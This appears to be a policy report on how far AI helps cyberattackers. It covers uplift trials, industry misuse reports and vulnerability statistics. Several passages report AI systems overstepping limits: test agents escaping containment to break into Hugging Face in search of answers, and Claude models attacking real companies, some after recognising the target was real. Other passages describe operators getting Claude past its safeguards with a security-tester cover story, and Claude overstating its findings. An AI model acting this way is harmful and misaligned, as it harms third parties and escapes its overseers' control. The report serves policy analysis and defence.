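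### Intrusion trials

Trials in which people try to break into computers are smaller, because each participant needs several hours and a network to attack. Most of the results for novices suggest that AI helps them somewhat, but the evidence is not firm.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that Meta, the US technology company, ran on its own staff. The 62 volunteers spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with Meta's model Llama 3 405B. With the model, those without security expertise completed 22% more stages of the attack, and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either. Because everyone worked without AI first, practice may also account for some of the novices' improvement.

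Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, tested whether code written by models from mid-2025 helped 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at simple attack tasks. Novices with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the gain could be negligible or substantial. A second analysis, comparing the groups task by task, found no significant difference. Among people who worked both with and without the code, weaker performers gained most.

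AISI commissioned the largest of these intrusion trials from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds, though the estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder two attacks, with or without AI, so those results provide very little evidence about uplift.

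AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. The researchers think it taught them some basics or motivated them to carry on. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused because of safeguards, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial of penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, found a much larger effect. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI agent. Each tester spent eight hours attacking an identical network and scored points for the weaknesses they demonstrated. Testers with AI averaged 66 points, compared with 27 for those without, though the highest individual score came from a tester without AI. More importantly, 13 of the 20 testers with AI got from the outer servers into the internal network, compared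 with 3 of the 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand.

AI also made the testers less careful about which systems they attacked. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI probed systems they had no permission to touch, compared with two of those without it. A criminal would not care about permission, but the finding matters to a hospital that hires testers to check its own network.

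Yu and colleagues may have found so much more uplift than Aguirre and colleagues for several reasons. Their participants already knew how to attack networks, and they used a newer model and an agent that could run tools itself. Getting into an internal network is also easier than completing a whole attack. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

It is also unclear whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Results from a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box support both answers. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams with AI solved 3.2 times as many challenges as human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5%. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports larger gains for experienced teams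 in the same contest. Neither comparison measures uplift reliably, because the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams were not randomly assigned, and the teams that brought AI agents may have been stronger to begin with.

None of these trials included a well-funded team. State hackers and criminals are unlikely to volunteer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which characteristics matter and look for those in ordinary volunteers. It also warns that AI companies' staff may have more technical skill than many of the attackers they stand in for, which is a reason for caution about Meta's "novices".

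### How many participants a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a task without AI, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 20%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} = 196$$

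Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The trial therefore needs about 200 people in each group, or 400 in total. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take almost 700 in each group, while detecting a jump from 15% to 65%, like the one among the penetration testers, would take about a dozen in each group.

A trial with 157 people, the size of RAND's, would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, and less if it analysed novices and technical participants separately. Such a trial could therefore find no significant uplift even if AI had doubled the success rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that when an underpowered study does detect an effect, it tends to exaggerate its size.

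Finding 400 novices is feasible, but 400 experts would have to give up a total of 3,200 working hours for an eight-hour task. A government could easily afford to pay them 1,000 yuan each, as Yu and colleagues paid their participants, for a total of 400,000 yuan. Finding that many experts who are free for a day would be harder. For well-funded attackers, researchers would study teams instead of individuals, so they would need about 200 teams in each group. They can reduce these numbers by matching participants, or by having each person work both with and without AI, in random order.

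Models also change while a study is under way. RAND's participants used models available in August 2025, and the results came out in late May 2026. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated, leading models could by then complete cyber tasks about four times as long. Researchers could give participants each new model as it comes out, but then people in the same group would use different models, and the result would be an average over a mixture that nobody uses in practice.

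### When an agent does the whole task

After the trial, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. RAND reports that the agent solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no expert knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck. The challenges included some that almost no one in the trial had solved, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work.

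If an agent can do the whole task, the user's skill no longer matters much, and testing the agent with 400 users adds little to testing it alone. Uplift is still meaningful because users differ in what they could have done without the agent. Only the control group, which works without AI, then needs human participants. Its results don't go out of date when a new model appears, so researchers could measure human performance once and compare each new agent with it.

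Some evidence suggests that attacks still benefit from human involvement. When Yu and colleagues ran their agent alone on the test network, it scored 76 points, more than the average tester who had its help, but it never reached the internal network. They ran it alone only once, though, and an agent that succeeded as often as the testers it assisted (65%) would still fail about one run in three. Their model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also fairly small, and stronger models have since taken over AISI's hardest range without human help.

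Even a fully autonomous agent needs someone who can get access to it, pay for it and profit from the break-in. Developers keep some attackers out by limiting access to their strongest models, but AISI found that open-weight models lag only briefly on narrow cyber skills, which suggests that these limits mostly delay attackers. Money can replace some technical skill. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the computing budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, with no expertise required of the user. That favours attackers with larger budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. At that price, attacking one hospital is cheap, but attacking 1,000 organisations would cost $168,000. A teenager could not raise that much, but an established ransomware group could recover it from a few victims.

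Criminals also need skills that intrusion trials do not test, such as choosing victims who will pay, laundering the money and avoiding arrest. This may partly explain why AI helped them less than the tests would suggest. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study, presented in June 2026, that found criminals were experimenting with AI but getting no real benefit from it. The study predates the strongest current agents.

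Trials also cannot estimate how many more people would take up crime because of AI, since the researchers decide who takes part. They can estimate how many more attempts each person could make in a day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines both changes in "volume uplift", which it defines as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same figure without AI. If AI doubled the number of attackers and let each make five times as many attempts, there would be ten times as many attempts in total, even if each were no more likely to succeed.

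## Reports of AI use in real attacks

Researchers choose the conditions of their tests and trials. To learn who uses AI in real attacks and what they gain from it, governments rely mainly on companies that encounter attacks in the course of their business. Each company sees only part of what happened.

### Three partial views

The Paris Peace Forum distinguishes three kinds of company by what they can observe. AI developers see what people ask their models to do, network-security firms see traffic between computers, and device-security firms see what programs do on a particular machine. The records that all three collect automatically are called telemetry.

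Suppose the group attacking the hospital has an account with a commercial chatbot. On Monday, a member asks the chatbot to repair a program that copies large numbers of files. On Thursday, the group breaks into the hospital's network, uses the repaired program to copy the patient records, and scrambles the originals.

| Company | What it sees | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's developer | Monday's request and the account that sent it | Whether anyone used the program, and against whom |
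| The firm that monitors the hospital's network | A large transfer to an unfamiliar server on Thursday night | Whether AI helped to write the program that sent the data |
| The firm whose security software runs on the hospital's computers | The program and the files it touched | Who or what wrote the program |

AI's role in the attack goes unnoticed because the evidence is split between the developer and the other two firms. The developer has the only direct evidence of AI use, but the request looks like one any office might send, so the developer has no reason to search for a victim. The other two firms know there is a victim but don't know that a chatbot was involved. Someone would have to match the two sets of records, for example by finding the same distinctive code in the chat and on the hospital's computers.

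Few people have a reason to look for evidence of AI use. During the attack, the hospital needs to stop the intruders and restore its systems, and the Forum points out that a defender rarely needs to know whether AI wrote the code. Afterwards, the incident report would list the unpatched log-in program as the cause. There is no agreed standard for flagging an incident as AI-related, so the report form may have no place to record AI use.

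The victim's own records are often incomplete as well. Gérôme Billois of the consultancy Wavestone writes in the Forum's white paper that most large companies his firm advises monitor AI use in their environments little or not at all. If the attackers had hijacked the hospital's AI assistant, the hospital might have no record of it.

### When the developer sees little or nothing

If the group runs an open-weight model on its own computer, any record of Monday's request stays with the group. Police might find it if they seize the computer. Otherwise, investigators have to infer AI use from traces on the victim's side.

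According to the Forum, resellers create large numbers of accounts with commercial AI services under false identities and sell anonymous access to them. The developer can still see the requests but not who is making them. If a reseller spreads one customer's requests over several accounts, each account may look harmless. When the developer bans an account, the reseller loses it, but the customer can move to another.

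The Forum believes that malicious activity is moving towards open-weight models. This is plausible because attackers gain privacy, but that privacy also makes the move hard to verify. If a developer detects half as much misuse as last year, its safeguards may be working, or attackers may have switched to models that nobody monitors. A government could not tell which explanation is right from the number of banned accounts alone.

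### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case of deliberate misuse. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

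Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It infers this from the pattern and pace of requests, which reached several per second at their peak. That pace is good evidence of automation, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time is between 1% and 14%. Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10 to 20%. Any such percentage also gives little weight to decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, which determine the harm but take only minutes.

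The figure does not measure uplift either. A well-funded state group could presumably have attacked 30 organisations without Claude, though outsiders do not know how much more staff and time it would have needed. Some of Claude's work was also less useful because it overstated the results. Its output included log-in details that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check it.

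Outsiders can verify little of Anthropic's account. The company does not name the victims, give the evidence linking the operation to China, or list technical traces, such as server addresses, that other firms could check against their own records. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting the victims, and it did share information with authorities, industry partners and some of those affected. Its commercial incentives are mixed. Admitting that its product helped spies is embarrassing, but describing how much the product can do may help sell it, and Anthropic uses the case to recommend AI for defence.

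Google can see attacks both as a developer of AI models and as an investigator of intrusions. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google Threat Intelligence Group, writes in the Paris Peace Forum's 2026 white paper that attackers already get "a meaningful boost" in speed, scale and sophistication from AI. His judgement is informed, but he gives no number or comparison group, so a government cannot tell from it how large the boost is.

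### The intrusion at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not at first know who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from end to end. It described many thousands of actions coming from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. It did not know which model the attacker was using, and thought it could be either an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. It reported the intrusion to the police.

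Hugging Face had thus correctly concluded that AI was involved without seeing any prompts, contrary to what the Forum's account of the three views would suggest. An agent that takes thousands of actions at machine speed leaves traces that a chatbot's help with a script does not. The cases that investigators recognise as AI-related therefore probably overrepresent highly automated attacks and underrepresent those in which AI gave a person some help.

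On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was its own models. It had been testing them, with reduced safeguards, on a set of hacking tasks. They had got out of their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A later technical report by OpenAI gives the sequence of events:

- **8 July:** Agents begin to get round the controls that keep them off the public internet.
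- **11 to 13 July:** They compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, having read Hugging Face's disclosure, contacts the company as a customer to ask whether its own data is safe.
- **19 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour in its own network, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI gives Hugging Face log-in details that it found during that investigation, so that Hugging Face can replace them. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.

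OpenAI learned that it was responsible through that coincidence, as *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also recounts. The name of an OpenAI server and an account with a third company then turned up in both investigations as well. The hospital example lacked this kind of match. It happened here because OpenAI contacted the victim for another reason and both companies had kept detailed records.

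Even a developer with complete records of model activity needs a reason to search them. OpenAI had more evidence than anyone about what its models were doing, but it did not link them to the break-in until a week after it ended. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The revised account also affects incident counts. On 18 July, a careful analyst would have recorded an AI-driven attack by an unknown attacker. By 22 July, the analyst would have had to reclassify it as an accident during a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was no malicious intent.

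Outsiders questioned the companies' first accounts. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies described materially different routes into the systems. OpenAI mentioned stolen log-in details and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face mentioned a malicious dataset. OpenAI also did not say what data its models had reached or for how long. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives publicly demanded more detail. OpenAI's technical report describes the use of both the log-in details and the dataset, so the first accounts were incomplete but compatible. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to assess the models' behaviour.

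OpenAI argues that the incident implies that capabilities measured in tests apply in the real world. The incident does show that they can. Hugging Face had security staff and AI-based detection, which AISI's ranges lack, and the agents still moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time on AISI's hardest range, took part, although an unreleased research model did much of the work. But one successful break-in doesn't show how often similar agents would fail against companies with similar defences, which governments would need to know. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as new but the techniques as familiar. On that view, a hospital mostly needs to take the precautions it already knows about, but more quickly.

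The incident also provides some evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, but a small hospital could not count on being offered the same access.

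### Test runs that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, and not because they had broken through any barrier. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access.

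In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the target was real but carried on. In the fifth run, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran while it was online for about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used log-in details from that system to get further into the company's network. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

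Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the break-in. The models had used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so their activity looked much like ordinary attacks. Statistics that rely on victims' reports would have missed both cases. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but it started looking for break-ins only on 23 July. It had found all three by the next day.

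Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate cannot be used to predict how often agents will attack real systems elsewhere. It depends on how many runs had an open connection, which Anthropic does not report, and on what the models were told to do. A developer with better-isolated tests might have no incidents, while one that deliberately gave its agents internet access might have many more.

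Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos likewise called OpenAI's case more of a containment story than an attacker story. If they are right, rules on how developers isolate and monitor their tests would do more to prevent similar incidents than rules against misuse. The incidents are still relevant to misuse, because a criminal could deliberately use a similar model to attack the same companies.

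### What the trend figures count

Governments cannot tell from individual cases whether attackers are using AI more. CrowdStrike, which tracks more than 250 groups of attackers, reported that AI-enabled operations rose by about 89% in 2025, according to the Paris Peace Forum.

The meaning of this figure depends on what counts as an AI-enabled operation. The term could cover only operations in which investigators found signs of AI, or any operation by a group known to use AI. Suppose ten groups known to use AI each carry out ten operations in 2024, for a total of 100. In 2025, nine more groups, which also carry out ten operations a year, start using AI to translate emails. Under the second definition, the total rises by 90% to 190, even though the number of attacks has not changed.

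If the figure counts only operations with signs of AI, it depends on how good investigators are at finding them:

$$\text{growth in the count} = \text{growth in actual use} \times \text{growth in the share detected}$$

If investigators became one and a half times as likely to recognise AI, an 89% rise in the count would mean that actual use grew by only 26% (1.89 ÷ 1.5 = 1.26). If attackers moved to models that are harder to observe, and the share detected fell by a quarter, actual use would have grown by 152% (1.89 ÷ 0.75 = 2.52). Investigators have probably become better at recognising AI since 2024, but nobody has measured by how much, so the 89% figure could overstate or understate the growth in actual use.

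CrowdStrike is best known for software that protects computers and other devices. According to the Forum, firms that sell such software usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and the Forum does not explain how CrowdStrike could. CrowdStrike also sells protection against the attacks it counts. The figure may still be right, and the company's customers give it a view of attacks that few governments have. But before quoting the figure, a negotiator should ask for the definition and the number of operations in each year.

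Other figures in the Forum's white paper have similar problems. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed more than 750 serious incidents. In the fastest of them, the median time from break-in to data theft was 72 minutes, about a quarter of what it had been a year earlier. That figure does not describe typical attackers, and ordinary automation could have contributed to the drop. KELA, a firm that monitors criminal forums, estimates that mentions of malicious AI tools on those forums rose by about 200% between 2023 and 2024. But a mention can be an advertisement, a question or a complaint that the tool does not work.

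Trends are just as hard to identify from developers' reports. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists one group label for Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025 and 37 for its misuse report of September 2026. The first report covered a single campaign and the second covered misuse in general, so the difference mostly reflects what Anthropic chose to write about.

Public agencies use language similar to the industry's. In November 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency warned that AI was industrialising attacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). A public agency has no products to sell, but its agreement with the industry is independent confirmation only if it has data from sources other than the same firms.

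Even a steep rise in AI use would be compatible with the University of Edinburgh's finding that criminals got no real benefit from it. The 89% figure therefore matters less to the Forum's case, which depends on how much AI helps attackers.

### Whether governments need evidence of misuse

The Forum mainly argues that the most serious gap for governance is in evidence of misuse, and that evidence of capability is much better. One reason to agree is that the crimes police see differ from the network break-ins that testers simulate. In its contribution to the Forum's white paper, INTERPOL reports that AI's effects are most visible in crimes that were already easy to commit on a large scale, such as online scams, phishing and identity theft. In Asia and the South Pacific, its main concerns include scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). In Africa, it stresses sextortion,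 in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. Many victims do not report it. A government that looked only at capability tests might prepare for sophisticated intrusions and overlook the fraud already affecting its citizens.

Others think that capability results already justify action. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of supercharging cyberattacks was months from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). Criminals cannot misuse a model before they have access to it, so a government that insists on evidence of misuse must wait until after release. It would probably have to wait for some time after that, given how long Anthropic took to find break-ins in its own transcripts. If attackers use open-weight models, the evidence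 may never arrive. The intrusion at Hugging Face also caused damage without anyone misusing a model.

How much evidence of misuse a government needs depends on the measure it is considering. It already has enough to require developers to isolate and monitor their tests, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed the failure that such a rule would address. Faster patching would help the hospital whether or not its attackers used AI. A government needs more evidence to restrict open-weight models, because restrictions could take away tools that defenders use, as Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The benefit of restrictions also depends on how many criminals use such models, how much they gain from them and what they would switch to, none of which capability tests can measure.

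The Forum's argument therefore holds for expensive measures that work by changing what attackers can use, but it is much weaker for precautions that are worthwhile whatever attackers do. The Forum also has a stake in the argument, because it is setting up a programme to collect evidence of misuse.

### The AI-Cyber Threat Index

The Paris Peace Forum launched that programme, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), on 8 July 2026. Its policy initiatives director, Adrien Abecassis, called the fragmentation of evidence "structural", because the people who defend networks and those who secure AI systems have long worked separately. Governments also have a reason to want a source of information other than AI companies. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* notes that these companies hold much of the expertise on leading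 models, which has raised concerns that US federal agencies rely too much on them to explain the threat.

INTAiC's main product is supposed to be an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index. The Paris Peace Forum promised the first edition for its meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026. Web and news searches in early December found neither the Index nor any coverage of it, but it may still have been published on time, since new pages can take a while to show up in searches. For now, the only material to assess is the plan in the July white paper.

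According to the plan, the Index will not track individual incidents. It will combine analyses that INTAiC's partners already publish or choose to contribute, and use them to assess how effective misuse is, how much capability it adds and what harm it does. The white paper lists five kinds of data to consider:

- records of abuse from AI developers
- signs of AI in malicious software, phishing campaigns and attackers' infrastructure
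- forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit
- prices and products on criminal markets
- anonymised records of harm in different sectors, including hospitals and local government

The market data could be especially useful because it does not require anyone to identify AI in a particular attack. If AI made breaking into hospitals much easier, brokers might offer more stolen access at lower prices. Prices could also fall for other reasons, such as lower demand after police arrest a large ransomware group, so the Index would also need to include the number of buyers.

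The plan is less convincing on uplift, or how much stronger AI makes the average hacker. It proposes to measure this using signals such as the speed and success of automated phishing campaigns. Those signals show only how attackers perform with AI, so they cannot separate AI's effect from the skill of early adopters.

Combining partners' analyses could also cause double counting. Hugging Face, OpenAI and CrowdStrike all have records of the July intrusion, and an index that received summaries from each might count one event as three. The Forum hopes to avoid the difficulty of identifying AI in single cases by tracking how the threat changes over time. But if the analyses label cases inconsistently, combining them will not remove the error.

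The results will also depend on who takes part. The Forum's published lists of contributors include Microsoft and Google Threat Intelligence Group, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose records are the source of the most detailed cases so far. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which contributed to the white paper, but contributing to the paper does not mean supplying data. If a large developer joined in the second year, the Index could show a jump in misuse simply because it had a new source. To measure a trend, the Forum would need at least two editions with the same definitions, and separate results for the partners that contributed to both.

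## Statistics on flaws, incidents and losses

If AI is making cyber attacks much worse, the effect should eventually appear in national and global totals, even if nobody can tell which attacks involved AI. The relevant figures are how many software flaws people record, how soon attackers exploit them, how many incidents organisations report, and how much money victims lose. The data on flaws are the most complete, but they are the least direct measure of harm.

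### Twice as many recorded flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures is the main public catalogue of software flaws, and each entry is called a CVE. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, runs the catalogue, and hundreds of companies and agencies can add entries. According to Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018), MITRE published the 100,000th entry in April 2018, almost 19 years after the catalogue began. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, less than 11 months into the year. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

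Most of the growth came during the year. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's count of monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Forecasters underestimated the increase. In mid-2026, FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, projected around 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026). By late September, experts were projecting 96,000, and the total passed that figure too, weeks before the year ended.

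The exact total depends on who is counting and how. VulnCheck reported 93,450 on 9 November, four days before its count of 100,222. Even at twice August's pace, four days would add fewer than 3,000 entries, so VulnCheck probably used different rules for the two counts. The difference hardly affects the conclusion that the number has roughly doubled, but it would matter in measuring a change of 5%.

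A CVE entry shows that somebody found and reported a flaw, not that anyone has used it in an attack. A flaw in a hospital's log-in program counts as one entry, and so does a minor bug in a program that hardly anyone uses. The CVE catalogue leaves out flaws that attackers keep to themselves and many that companies quietly fix in their own products.

The mix of flaws has also changed. Trend Micro reports that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved. The total rose by half in the first half of 2026, so if the share halved over the same period, the number of critical flaws fell by about a quarter. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's finding that flaws discovered with AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Both findings can be true, because Trend Micro's covers all flaws and Google's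 covers only those credited to AI.

### The share and the number that attackers exploit

VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By mid-November the list had 1,363 entries for 2026, or about 1.4% of the flaws recorded. The share was also 1.4% in the first half of the year.

The number of exploited flaws can double even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same. If attackers exploit 1.4% of recorded flaws, then 50,000 recorded flaws mean 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 mean 1,400. The workload of the hospital's technicians depends on the number, since each exploited flaw in a program they use is another urgent job.

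In reality, the share fell and the number still rose. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's total. The share has since dropped by about a quarter, and the number has grown by more than half with several weeks of the year left. Two other lists also show an increase:

| Who counts | Exploited flaws, 2026 | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Change in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
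| VulnCheck | 1,363 by mid-November | 884 | +78% |
| CISA, the US cyber defence agency | 324 by 27 November | 224 | at least +45% |
| Google | 141 from January to August | 127 | +67% |

The CISA figures come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) and Google's from Greig. CISA compiles its list for US federal agencies, while VulnCheck's is much longer because it accepts evidence from dozens of companies and volunteer groups. Growth in all three counts is stronger evidence that exploitation is rising than growth in any one would be, though they share some sources and all tend to rise when more people look for attacks. The daily rate of recorded flaws rose by about 140% over the same period, so exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery.

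In the summer, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs rose by 45%. Garrity concluded that AI's impact had been "real but modest". He warned that it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up, because attackers often exploit flaws months or years after disclosure. If the November total uses the same definition, VulnCheck added another 868 in the following four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate.

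That delay also makes the 1.4% hard to interpret. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws first exploited in a period by the number published in it, and the two groups only partly overlap. If the number of published flaws suddenly doubles, the share falls because attackers have had little time to exploit the new ones. The share is therefore a poor guide to the chance that attackers will eventually exploit a given flaw.

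### Time from disclosure to exploitation

The time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack is how long a hospital has to install a patch. Garrity reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future gives an average of 72 hours for 2025 and 24 hours for 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026).

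These figures differ by a factor of 80 for 2026, so they can't be measuring the same thing. VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers ignored for months or years. An average of one day is possible only if the sample consists almost entirely of fast attacks. CrowdStrike counts from a different event, the publication of code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to Cornelißen, CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which such code existed began within 48 hours of its publication. A diplomat who hears that attackers now need only a day should ask which flaws the figure covers and what event it counts from.

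The median or average time to exploitation can also fall without attackers getting any faster. Suppose attackers exploit 100 recent flaws 30 days after publication and 100 older ones after 200 days, for an average of 115 days. Then researchers start publishing twice as many flaws, and attackers exploit the same share of them as quickly as before. For a while, attackers will be exploiting 200 recent flaws but still only 100 older ones, so the average will drop to 87 days. This may explain some of the fall in VulnCheck's median, since the number of published flaws did rise steeply.

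Garrity's other figures suggest that the fastest attacks did not become more common in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. The drop in the median therefore seems to come mostly from flaws that attackers exploited after the first month.

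Even so, the drop could matter a great deal to organisations that patch slowly. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. An organisation that patches 90 days after publication would be in time for more than half of exploited flaws if the median were 120 days, but for fewer than half if it were 80. An organisation that patches too late might still escape, because the first attack anywhere in the world is unlikely to target it.

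### Why the count doubled

Attackers have no reason to report the flaws they find, so the number of CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws) mainly reflects how hard defenders look and how they record the results. The growth in CVEs could come from AI-assisted searches, changes in recording practice, or both.

According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that most of the new entries come from searches with AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company attributes the volume to language models. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

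Few CVE entries mention AI. Garrity combined two lists of flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and got 1,061, equal to about 3% of the roughly 35,000 CVEs in the first half of the year. The true share is probably much higher, since nobody has to say how they found a flaw, but there is no way to tell from the catalogue whether it is 20% or 70%.

Changes in how flaws are recorded have misled people before. According to Garrity, the recorded number of exploited flaws rose sharply from 2024, and the rise closely tracked three companies' decision to issue many more CVEs for WordPress plug-ins, the small add-ons that millions of websites use. Attackers may have been exploiting just as many plug-ins earlier, through flaws that had no CVE number. FIRST's forecasters believe structural changes in reporting also contributed to the 2026 rise, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).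 Researchers could test this by counting only entries from organisations that issued CVEs under the same rules in both years.

The surge might also be temporary. Readers of the Linux news site LWN discuss whether programmers are clearing a backlog of old bugs (rgmoore, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*). If so, the count should fall once programmers have found most of the old bugs, provided that they check new code just as carefully. The age of the faulty code would help show whether this is happening.

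More discovery by defenders can also help attackers, who learn about a flaw when it is published. In early 2026, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, software that companies use for remote access. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Without the agent, the flaw might have stayed unknown for years, or a criminal might have found it first, with no patch available.

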